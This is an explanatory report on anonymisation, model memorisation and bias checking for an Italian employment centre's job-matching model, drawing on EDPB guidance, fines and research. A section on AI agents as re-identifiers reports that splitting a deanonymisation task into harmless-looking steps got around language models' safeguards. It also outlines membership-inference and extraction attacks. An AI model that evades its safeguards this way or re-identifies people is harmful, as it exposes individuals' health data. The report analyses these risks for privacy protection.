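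After sorting the columns, the program by Khan and colleagues described in the section on screening coarsens the riskiest quasi-identifiers first, then calculates k, l and t. It accepts a table if k and l are at least 2 and t is at most 0.8, so Anna's group would pass, although the table raises the neighbour's confidence from 20% to 91%.

In a test on two mock tables about people with multiple sclerosis, the program grouped exact ages into two bands, disease subtypes into three categories, and years of diagnosis into five-year bands.

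| Result | Table of 500 rows | Table of 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-identifiers coarsened | 5 | 3 |
| k before and after | 1 and 4 | 1 and 110 |
| l after | 2 | 2 to 6, depending on the attribute |
| t after | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Information lost | 69.3% | 69.1% |

Khan and colleagues measured the loss with non-uniform entropy, which compares how common a value was before and after coarsening. If ten people are aged 39 and a hundred are in the new age band, each of those ten records loses log₂(100/10), or 3.3 bits. The paper defines the score as information loss and reports its inverse, about 31%, as the usefulness that remains. But it also describes setting the program to prefer the columns with the highest score, which would be the columns that lost the most. If the paper's definition is right, both tables lost more than two-thirds of their information.

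In the larger table, coarsening two columns gave k = 6 at a loss of 54%. Coarsening the third raised k to 110 and the loss to 69%. The centre might reasonably stop at two columns. But the loss doesn't measure how much worse a model would perform. A model that only uses whether somebody is over 40 would perform almost as well when exact ages become two bands. To measure the effect on performance, the centre would have to train a model on each version and compare the rankings.

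Khan and colleagues credit the larger table with the much higher k, since values are less often unique among more people. But the program counted five quasi-identifiers in the small table and only three in the large one, and having fewer quasi-identifiers would raise k by itself. The program also left out sex, because it scored a column with two values as harmless. In a group of three women and one man, anyone who knew the man's sex could therefore pick him out. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and want future versions to let users mark such columns by hand.

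### The fine against IQVIA

In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected IQVIA Solutions Italy's k-anonymity assessment and fined the company €7 million over a database with health information on about a million patients of 800 family doctors. An add-on that IQVIA had commissioned extracted the records from the doctors' software (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*). The doctors received their software subscription for free. IQVIA used the database for studies that pharmaceutical companies requested and reported the results as aggregates.

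In the IQVIA case, each patient kept the same code for years. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), this made it possible to track patients over time and, when combined with their birth year, sex, location, diagnoses and prescriptions, to single them out by reasonably available means.

IQVIA cited a k-anonymity assessment with a final risk value of 3, which it called low. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that the Garante was not persuaded, because k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling people out. A rough calculation supports the Garante. If the million patients were spread evenly over 80 birth years and two sexes, each group would have 6,250 people, but a few known dates could still single someone out, as they did for the neighbour who had seen Anna go into the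 centre. If patients see their doctor on 2% of days at random, an average of only about 0.05 people in a group would have visits on any three given dates, so an employer who knows the dates of three sick notes could probably find the employee.

The database also contained direct identifiers of about 3,370 patients, with health information for about 3,080 of them. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, and IQVIA had not checked what the add-on extracted. Calculating k on the coded columns would not have found these identifiers.

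In Hennis's account, the Garante treats data that fail any one of the three tests as pseudonymised, and therefore personal. The EDPB's draft is more lenient, since failing a test leads to further analysis. The stricter reading probably made no difference to IQVIA, whose records were detailed enough to fail the further analysis too, but it would matter for the cinema survey. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). The CNIL had already fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May 2026 over two health data warehouses. One of them drew on about 14,000 pharmacies, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2026). In that case too, the company argued unsuccessfully that the data were anonymous.

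### Re-identification experiments

In the classic demonstration from the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the medical record of Massachusetts governor William Weld in insurance data released without names. A state agency had removed the names of state employees but left their postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and found six people with Weld's birth date. Three were men, and Weld was the only one of them in his postcode, so she could match him to his record.

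Sweeney later estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, sex and full birth date. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure as 63% in 2006. A rough count gives a similar range. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates make about 58,400 combinations, so about 86% of people are unique in a postcode area of 8,500 residents and about 60% in one of 30,000. Sweeney's estimate fell to 0.04% when she used only the year of birth instead of the full date. This is good evidence for reducing Anna's birth date to a decade, though those postcode areas held far more people than the centre's register does.

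The second well-known experiment used data with no demographic columns. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), whose paper the EDPB cites on linkage, studied film ratings that Netflix had published for almost 500,000 subscribers. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to isolate 99% of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Any long list of events, such as prescriptions, visits to the centre or job applications, can isolate a person's record in the same way.

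Medical images can also identify people. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a public collection of chest X-rays to predict whether two images showed the same person, and it was right about 96% of the time. To name a patient, an attacker also needs an X-ray of that patient with a name attached, which a hospital employee or an insurer may well have. Removing the name from an image therefore does little to protect the patient from people who have access to such an X-ray.

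### AI agents as re-identifiers

Until recently, most of these attacks needed a specialist and structured data, but language models can work from ordinary text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes an attack that matches people across two collections of pseudonymous writing. A model extracts details that might identify the writer, an embedding search finds similar profiles, and a model then reasons about the best candidates and rejects doubtful ones. In the best result, the attack found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that precision.

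In a collection of 1,000 people who all have a true match, these rates would mean 680 correct identifications and about 76 wrong ones. The people in the tests had written a lot online, and a feature table gives an agent much less to work with.

Tianshi Li (2026) tested re-identification on data closer to a research release. Anthropic had published interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI. Li gave 24 of the scientists' interviews to ordinary language models with web search. The models linked six of the interviews to particular publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Li also found that splitting the task into harmless-looking steps could get around the models' safeguards.

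Agents also reduce the time and cost of identifying people, which both count in the legal test. If a person needs two hours to search for each of the 2,000 candidates, the whole register takes 4,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work. If an agent does each search for €2, the register costs €4,000 and may take a day. The EDPB expects agents to cut the cost of known techniques and of gathering public information from many places. It says time and cost already seldom rule out the techniques themselves. Time and cost matter more where the missing information is scattered or hard to reach.

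For the centre, this makes Anna's screened record riskier than it would have been a few years ago. Matching it to her public professional profile used to take patience, but an agent can now try it for every candidate. The coarser version, with zones and decades, gives an agent far less to search for.

The centre can test this by giving an agent the records as the institute would receive them and asking it to identify the people in them. The records should come from consenting volunteers, because searching the web for a real candidate's details discloses health data to the search provider. If the agent correctly names several volunteers, the table isn't ready. Naming none is weaker evidence that it is ready, since an attacker may have better tools or know something the agent couldn't find.

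### The dispute over the draft guidelines

The consultation on the draft ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and the EDPB publishes the comments it receives. Much of the public argument has come from law firms, whose clients would have to apply the criteria. The Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), Berlin's data protection authority, helped lead the drafting and says the guidelines create more legal certainty. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) calls the framework principled and adaptable but warns that organisations may need considerable analysis to reach a confident conclusion. Freshfields also thinks the final version will probably keep the essence of the draft.

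For each recipient, the centre would have to list who might obtain the table, what they know and which techniques they could use, then keep records of the tests and repeat them as technology improves. Anonymising the table is itself processing of health data. The centre can presume that its existing legal ground and exception cover the anonymisation only if it belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose, which is doubtful when the centre anonymises the table to supply a research institute.

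The role of contracts is the most contested point. Lewis Silkin (2026) questions whether the EDPB goes further than the Court of Justice. The Court would disregard means of identification that are practically impossible, while the EDPB's list of people to consider includes cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, though the EDPB says that not all of them matter in every case. Lewis Silkin also compares the draft with the ICO's guidance, which gives contracts a larger role in controlled releases. The ICO has a "motivated intruder" test, in which the controller imagines a determined person with access to public resources. This test would be a useful addition to the EDPB's framework, especially now that an agent can take the intruder's role.

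Critics also accuse the EDPB of inconsistency. In *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, Rijo (2026) reports on the EDPB's letter about the search data that Google must share with rival search engines under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The EDPB accepted anonymisation that relies partly on contracts, although it called the click data highly unique. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, wrote in the letter that its comments might not apply to other cases, because in Google's case the European Commission specifies binding measures and should monitor them. This distinction has some merit. The centre couldn't rely on the same arrangement, because no authority would specify or monitor its contract with an institute.

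*Context Is Not a Loophole*, a post on the blog digidata (2026), objects to strictness more generally. It argues that if lawful anonymisation for a particular recipient becomes too unattractive, controllers will go on processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. The centre, for example, might send the institute record 48213 in full under a data protection agreement because that takes less work than coarsening it. But the institute would then owe Anna duties under the GDPR, and she could exercise her rights, so she may still be better off than if her data were wrongly called anonymous.

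Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen (2026), in *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, welcome the contextual approach for medical research because a recipient of coded trial data may be able to treat it as anonymous. They also expect the anonymisation criteria to be hard to meet for detailed clinical and genomic records.

Genomes are the hardest case. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes a hospital that shares whole-genome sequences with a research institute for a study of a rare disease. The institute gets no names and no key, but a patient may be identifiable through a relative's genetic data, which neither the hospital nor the institute holds. Keeping the dataset from relatives doesn't help, because their data can still be used to identify the patient. Chatzitheodorou notes that the draft does not yet address this scenario. How it is resolved would also affect whether a health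 data access body could release the sequences as anonymised data under the European Health Data Space.

A genome can identify a person through their relatives' data. Erlich and colleagues (2018) studied a genealogy database of 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. A family tree and the person's rough age and location can then narrow the search to a few people. The centre could replace Anna's municipality with a zone, but a hospital cannot coarsen a whole genome in the same way without destroying what the researchers need. An institute that can copy the sequences and compare them with such a database should treat them as personal data. It has a stronger case for anonymity if it can analyse them only inside a secure environment that prevents copying, and if the law forbids re-identification.

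## What the trained model retains

Once the data team has trained its matching model, the centre could delete the feature table and keep only the model. Whether the centre would still hold data about Anna Conti depends on the kind of model and on how closely training fitted it to her rows.

### How a record survives training

Some methods store training rows. A nearest-neighbour model scores a new candidate-employer pair by looking up the most similar past pairs, so the saved model contains the whole feature table. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between matches and non-matches, keeps the rows nearest to that boundary. If the team deletes the table but keeps either model, some or all of the rows remain.

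Decision trees don't store rows, but they can retain figures calculated from one person's rows alone. A tree uses a series of yes/no tests to sort rows into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf an output. Kuznetsov and colleagues allowed up to eight tests in a row in their best tree model, LightGBM, which allows 256 leaves. If all eight tests concerned the candidates and split them evenly, each leaf would hold about eight of the centre's 2,000 candidates. Real splits are uneven, so some leaves may hold one person. By default LightGBM requires at least 20 rows in a leaf, but Anna alone has 250. If a leaf holds 25 of her rows and nobody else's, and five of them are matches, a single tree outputs 0.2 for that leaf, which is her own success rate across those rows. LightGBM adds up many small trees (200 in the Veneto study), so the model doesn't contain that figure in this form, but such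 a leaf still adjusts the score using her rows alone.

A saved LightGBM file also lists the number of rows in each leaf and the lowest and highest value of each numerical feature. If the team had used exact months instead of bands, anyone who opened the file could see the longest period of unemployment on the register.

According to Oualha, language models can reproduce whole passages of their training data word for word, and they memorise text more often when it occurs many times in that data. If a case manager pasted the same sentence about Anna's multiple sclerosis into twelve follow-up notes, a model trained on those notes would be more likely to retain it than a sentence that occurred once.

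The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including rare records, duplicates, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without a formal privacy guarantee. The centre's table contains rare work limits and repeats each candidate's features in 250 rows. The CNIL would therefore expect the centre to run attacks on its own model before calling it anonymous. A model with none of these signs may still have memorised personal data.

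### Membership inference and extraction

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record, or most of it, tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Models tend to give more confident answers on records they were trained on. The attacker trains several models on similar data, some with a particular record and some without it, and learns how their answers differ. The attacker then submits Anna's record to the centre's model and checks which pattern the answer fits. If the attack succeeds, it reveals that she is on a register for people with disabilities.

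Shokri and colleagues (2017) tried to identify which Texas hospital records had been used to train models that predicted medical procedures. About 66% of the records their attack flagged had been in the training data, compared with 50% for guessing. On a census table with a yes/no prediction about income, the figure was 50.3%. On shopping data, it rose from 50.5% for a model with two output categories to 93.5% for one with 100. A matching model that only outputs "match" or "no match" should therefore leak little about the average candidate.

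That average can hide a few exposed people, though. Suppose half of 2,000 records were in the training data, and an attack classifies ten people with certainty and guesses for the rest. Its accuracy is only 50.25%, which looks harmless despite the risk to those ten. Carlini and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend measuring how many training records an attack finds while raising almost no false alarms. Oualha notes that models tend to memorise rare classes, which makes minorities easy targets. At the centre, these would be candidates with unusual disabilities.

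It's easier to confirm that a clinical note was in a model's training data than to reconstruct the note. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) tried to identify which American hospital notes had been used to train language models and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for an earlier attack and 0.5 for guessing. Lehman and colleagues (2021) tried simple methods of extracting patients' details from a similar model and recovered nothing meaningful.

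In an extraction attack, the attacker has a language model generate a large amount of text, without starting from a known record, and picks out passages to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. Carlini and colleagues (2021) examined 1,800 such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Of these, 78 contained people's names or contact details. Nasr and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Both experiments used general models trained on web text, so the rates for a small model trained on case notes could be higher or lower.

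A model that predicts a health condition can also leak personal data, even if it produces no text. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model estimates people's risk of lung cancer from their location, medical history and habits. Few of the patients come from certain areas, so somebody might be able to tell from the model's scores whether one of those patients has the disease.

### When a model counts as anonymous

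In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, such as a voice model adapted to imitate a particular person, cannot be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

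The controller has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model, including people who were never meant to have access to it. An internal model that only a few employees can reach may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The EDPB lists evidence that an authority might look at, such as how the developer chose and filtered the data, which training methods it used, and how well the model withstood known attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attack tested. If the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the controller breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

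The centre's nearest-neighbour model is clearly not anonymous, because it contains the records. A LightGBM model is harder to assess. Someone who copied the file would get leaf values and row counts but no names, and would need to know most of Anna's features to find the leaves that apply to her. A former colleague might know enough. The centre could reasonably treat the model as personal data without settling the question, since it has to protect the matching system anyway.

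The CNIL also says that using a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if the system has strong barriers against extraction. The provider must always test the system by attacking it, and should publish enough for users to check the result. This could help a hospital that queries a supplier's model online, but not the supplier, who still has the model.

### The Hamburg view

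Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had reached a different conclusion. It argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. A language model splits text into fragments called tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model keeps only numbers that express how likely one fragment is to follow another. The HmbBfDI reasoned that an IP address or a vehicle number points to someone, while these numbers describe patterns of language. On this view, people's rights would cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. In 2023, Denmark's authority had compared a model to a statistical report.

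The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training data, but argued that plausible text about a person may match the training data by coincidence, that attackers need the original data to check what they have found, and that such attacks take disproportionate effort or may be illegal.

The argument from tokens seems weak because it would apply to any encoded file. A single byte of a compressed document contains no information about Mia Müller, even when the whole document does. The deciding factor is whether somebody can get the information back out. The argument about effort is stronger in principle, since the Court of Justice uses the same test, but $200 for 10,000 passages is not a disproportionate cost. In any case, the argument doesn't apply to the centre's matching model, because a leaf fitted to Anna's rows holds a number about her rather than a pattern of language.

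The Hamburg authority appears to have abandoned its position. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that it did so explicitly at a hearing of the Higher Regional Court in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In July 2025 Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* takes the same middle position as the EDPB, that some models are anonymous and others may contain personal data.

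Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a trained model contains its training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that a language model's parameters contained song lyrics that the model could reproduce, while the High Court in London held that an image generator did not store copies of its training pictures. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether a trained model contains the personal data it was trained on.

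### If the training was unlawful

Suppose a vendor pools the records of several centres without a valid legal ground, trains a matching model, and sells it to Anna's centre. Under the Hamburg view, the violation concerns only the vendor, and the centre may use the model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

If the model still contains personal data and the vendor itself uses the model, an authority judges case by case whether the original violation makes that use unlawful. If the vendor relies on legitimate interests, the authority counts the violation against the vendor when balancing those interests against people's rights.

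If another controller uses the model, as the centre would here, it must first make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. Suppliers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must declare that their systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB would take such a declaration into account but not treat it as conclusive.

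If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The data protection authority can still act on the training itself. Its options range from a fine to an order to erase the dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

The Opinion doesn't settle what happens if the developer lacked an Article 9 exception for health data, because the EDPB analysed only violations of Article 6 and the general principle of lawfulness. It does note that Italy's privacy code forbids using data processed in breach of data protection rules. An Italian centre that learns of such a breach should probably stop using a model that still contains the data.

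### Differential privacy

Attack tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, by adding random noise during training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

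Differentially private training is almost as likely to produce a given model without any one person's records as with them. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be. δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails, and should be far below one divided by the number of people in the training data.

With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that Anna was in the training data, which means odds of 1 to 1. Learning from the model can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72/3.72 = 73%. Somebody who starts at 10% can reach at most 23%.

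Differential privacy doesn't hide what the model learns about people in general. If the model learns that candidates who cannot stand for long rarely stay in shop jobs, anybody could apply that to Anna, even if she had never registered. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation recommends a similar comparison, between results produced with and without one person's record.

To train a neural network this way, the software works out how each person's rows would change the model. It scales down any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together, and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. It has to do this per person because, if it treated each row as a separate individual, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row would weaken to ε = 250 for Anna, which is too weak to be useful.

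The noise added for differential privacy distorts small counts the most. The usual method for publishing a count with ε = 1 shifts it by one on average. That is an error of 0.25% in a count of 400 candidates who cannot stand for an hour, but 25% in a count of four who need a sign-language interpreter. A model trained with differential privacy will likewise tend to work worst for candidates with rare needs.

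The EDPB counts differential privacy as evidence that a model is anonymous, but neither the Opinion nor the draft on anonymisation sets a maximum ε. Real attacks on such a model usually achieve much less than the 73% ceiling, which is the worst case.

### Five employment centres and one model

Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) set out to train a matching model for employment centres in Verona, Vicenza, Padua, Treviso and Venice without pooling the centres' records. They used federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. The developers simulated the five centres by dividing synthetic candidate-company pairs according to where the people and companies were located, which gave each centre between 106,978 and 144,052 training rows.

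Five centres trained models in two ways. In the first, each centre trained its own LightGBM model, and the system averaged the five predictions, weighted by each centre's number of rows. In the second, the centres jointly trained a neural network over 30 rounds. In each round, every centre made five passes over its data and sent its updated parameters to a coordinator, which averaged them and returned the result.

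Parameter updates can reveal training data, so the developers protected them in two ways. Each centre added noise for differential privacy, with a stated total of ε = 1.0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The centres also masked their updates using secret random numbers shared between pairs of centres. For example, if Verona's value is 0.30, Padua's is 0.50 and their secret number is 5.12, Verona adds the number and sends 5.42, while Padua subtracts it and sends −4.62. The coordinator learns the sum, 0.80, but neither value. The centres keep shares of the secrets behind the masks, so any three of the five can remove the masks of a centre that drops out. When two centres dropped out in rounds 11 and 16, the F1 score was still 0.768 and 0.772. However, three centres working with the coordinator could unmask another centre's update. The developers assumed that all participants would follow the protocol.

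| Model | F1 | ROC-AUC | Noise for differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on pooled data | 0.9011 | 0.708 | No |
| Five LightGBM models, combined | 0.9007 | 0.687 | No |
| Neural network on pooled data | 0.8276 | 0.695 | No |
| Neural network, federated | 0.7882 | 0.717 | No |
| Neural network, federated with noise and masks | 0.7881 | 0.717 | Yes |

The study's abstract reports an F1 score of 0.9011 alongside the privacy guarantee, but the score comes from LightGBM on pooled data, and the guarantee covers only the neural network. The gap in F1 between the two models matters less than it seems, because always answering "match" would score about 0.88. The private network did slightly better than LightGBM on ROC-AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks employers.

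The developers recommend the combined LightGBM models for immediate use, although the models have no formal protection. Using them also requires sharing between centres. To score Anna with all five models, either her centre needs copies of the other four, including whatever information their leaves retain, or the other centres need her features, which are health data. The developers mention combining predictions without sending parameters, which suggests the second option.

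The neural network's differential-privacy guarantee doesn't hold either. By the standard formula for normally distributed noise, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, a single release with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ needs a noise multiplier of about 5.3, and thirty rounds need about 29. The study used 0.0323, so ε for the whole training would run into the thousands, even counting the noise of all five centres together. The developers also miscalculated ε per round. Their rule of dividing ε by √30 gives 0.18, not the 0.033 they report, which is 1/30.

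The paper describes its privacy guarantee as covering a centre's entire dataset. Such a guarantee would also protect each candidate, but hiding one centre's contribution among only five takes a great deal of noise. The reported drop in F1 was only 0.0001, which should have prompted a check of whether the guarantee holds.

They also report no attack on the finished model, although the centres could easily run one. The centres could invent 100 records, train the model with a random 50 of them, and ask a colleague to guess which ones were included. If ε = 1 and the colleague wrongly flags two of the 50 left out, they should correctly flag only five or six of the 50 included. If they correctly flag 25, the claimed ε is almost certainly wrong.

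### Removing a person from a model

Kuznetsov and colleagues would meet deletion requests by retraining, and the work this takes differs greatly between their two designs. With separate LightGBM models, only Anna's own centre has to retrain. This resembles SISA, a method Oualha describes, in which developers split the data into parts, train a model on each, and retrain only the affected model. With the neural network, every centre's data has shaped the parameters since the first round, so all five would have to repeat the training. At 8 to 12 seconds a round, 30 rounds take four to six minutes of computing, though coordinating the five centres would probably take longer.

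The study's use of a blockchain is harder to reconcile with deletion, because a blockchain is a shared ledger whose entries nobody can practically change or delete. The system hashes each record with a key derived from a password, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root. It writes only the root to the blockchain. Anyone with a record, its password and a short list of intermediate hashes (14 for 10,000 records) can later prove that the record hasn't changed.

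The root alone reveals nothing about Anna, and nobody could practically work back from it to her record. The root is probably not personal data once the centre has deleted her record, her password and the hashes that depend on them. But the centre can't easily delete her hash, because it is part of the proof for the record next to hers. The centre must either keep the hash, which is computed from her health data, or rebuild the tree and publish a new root. Destroying her password makes the hash very hard to exploit, so keeping it may be defensible.

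In draft guidelines from April 2025, the EDPB advised organisations to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. The developers prefer a blockchain to a signed log because outsiders can verify it and it lasts longer than an institution's own files. For an employment centre, a signed log kept by another public body seems the better choice, because outsiders could still check the records and that body could delete entries.

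### What synthetic records protect

Synthetic records look like real ones but describe nobody in particular. Usually a program learns the patterns in real data and generates new rows from them. The centre could give a software developer records of 2,000 invented candidates, and none of the rows would belong to Anna Conti.

The program that generates synthetic rows is a trained model, and it can retain information about people in the ways described above. If the register it was trained on contains only one bell-founder with two missing fingers, the program can only have learned that combination from him. A synthetic bell-founder with two missing fingers therefore reveals that he is on the register. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB treats synthetic data like AI models in this respect, so both can fail the No Inference criterion.

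Stadler and colleagues (2022) compared synthetic data with older methods of anonymisation. They found that synthetic data either left some people open to inference attacks or lost much of its usefulness, and that nobody could predict which patterns a generator would preserve. A generator trained with differential privacy gives a privacy guarantee, but its output is less accurate for rare cases.

The word "synthetic" also covers methods that hide much less. Kuznetsov and colleagues balanced their training data with SMOTE, which creates a new row between two similar rows x and x′:

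x_new = x + u · (x′ − x)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. In a table with 250 rows per candidate, the row most similar to one of Anna's is often another of hers. Both rows contain her real birth decade, skills and work limits, so the artificial row made from them does too, and only the employer's details change.

Synthetic rows written entirely from rules, without any real records, are the safest kind. A programmer can decide that 20% of the invented candidates cannot stand for an hour, and if that figure comes from published statistics, no real person's file is used. Such data are good enough for testing software, but they can't show which placements last, because a model trained on them learns only the programmer's rules.

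## Checking for bias when health fields are restricted

A recruiter that removes every health field from its model can still disadvantage disabled applicants. Many of them have long gaps in their work history, because of treatment or because employers turned them down, and a model can learn to score applicants lower for those gaps. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 fictitious CVs to US employers. Callbacks fell as the length of unemployment increased, with most of the drop in the first eight months. A model trained on such employers' decisions would probably also score long-term unemployed applicants lower, including Anna Conti, who has been out of work for 14 months.

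The gap then acts as a proxy, a neutral value that stands in for a protected characteristic. Under EU law, a neutral practice that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

### Why the recruiter cannot measure it

Suppose Anna is one of 1,000 people who apply for bookkeeping jobs through a general recruiter, and 100 of them have a disability. The model has no disability field. It invites 40% of applicants with a gap of less than 12 months and 10% of those with a longer one:

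| Applicants | Invited, gap under 12 months | Invited, gap of 12 months or more | Invited, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a disability | 324 of 810 (40%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 333 of 900 (37%) |
| With a disability | 16 of 40 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Everyone | 340 of 850 (40%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 355 of 1,000 (35.5%) |

The model treats people with the same gap alike, yet disabled applicants get invitations at little more than half the rate of the others. The recruiter has only the bottom row of the table and doesn't know how many disabled applicants have long gaps, so the recruiter can tell only that their invitation rate is between 10% and 40%.

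*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) shows that the same problem arises with any proxy, using an example based on a Dutch student-grant agency. The agency looks for fraud using a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. To find out whether these factors stand in for ethnicity, it has to know some students' ethnicity and test how well the factors predict it. It has to test them together as well as one by one, because a factor that reveals nothing about ethnicity alone may do so when combined with others.

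Published statistics can sometimes replace the missing column. If they showed that 60% of disabled job seekers have long gaps, the recruiter could estimate the rate for its disabled applicants as 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22% without asking anybody. But its applicants may differ from job seekers in general. If only 30% of its disabled applicants have long gaps, their true rate is 31%, which is much less alarming. Van Bekkum raises the same objection to using ethnicity figures by postcode for the grant agency.

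Everyone at Anna's employment centre has a disability, so the useful comparison is between kinds of disability or limits on work. The centre already holds most of that information for matching. It would have the same problem as the recruiter with any data it had screened out, such as diagnoses, or never collected, such as ethnicity.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The centre's matching system is probably high-risk too. Under Article 10(2), the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination,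 and take appropriate measures against them. A provider that builds on another company's language model may be unable to get the information it needs to do this.

Article 10(5) let providers use special category data for that examination under six conditions. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement to change it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. It belongs to the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers separated from the GDPR amendments still under debate. It deletes Article 10(5) and moves the six conditions, almost unchanged, to a new Article 4a:

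| Condition | What the recruiter would have to do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try invented CVs and published statistics first |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, state-of-the-art security, pseudonymisation | Block the training program from reading the disability column |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality | Name the few people with access and log each use |
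| (d) No transmission to other parties and no access by them | Keep the column from its clients and outside researchers |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) Records of why the data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | Add the reasons to its GDPR records |

The processing must also be strictly necessary. Van Bekkum reads this in light of the Court of Justice's data protection rulings, under which a measure is necessary only if a less intrusive one would not be effective. Article 4a provides the basis in EU law that the GDPR's substantial public interest exception requires, but the recruiter must still meet a condition in Article 6 of the GDPR.

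Condition (d) may be the hardest to interpret. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, concludes that a European developer would break it by sharing the data with overseas specialists in unbiased AI, even if the specialists only wanted to help. It is less clear whether a firm that merely hosts the recruiter's database is an "other party". The GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors, but Article 4a uses a different phrase and doesn't define it.

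The biggest change is who may use the exception. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum notes that a Dutch dating app therefore could not use it, even though the national human rights institute had required the app to correct its algorithm. Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers (organisations that use AI systems) of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but it creates no duty to look for bias.

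Under the extension, a hiring company that deploys a system can probably use sensitive data to check its decisions after launch, because the wording for deployers isn't limited to the datasets used in development. Providers of high-risk systems are still tied to Article 10(2), which concerns those datasets, even though Article 72 makes them responsible for monitoring a system after launch. A provider could argue that it collects the monitoring results as testing data for the next version, which seems reasonable if it does retrain on them.

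According to Mondaq, the EDPB and the EDPS recommended a narrower rule that would allow such processing only where it is strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious. The final text also requires strict necessity, but instead of a sufficiently serious risk of harm, it requires that the biases be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, which is easy to argue in recruitment.

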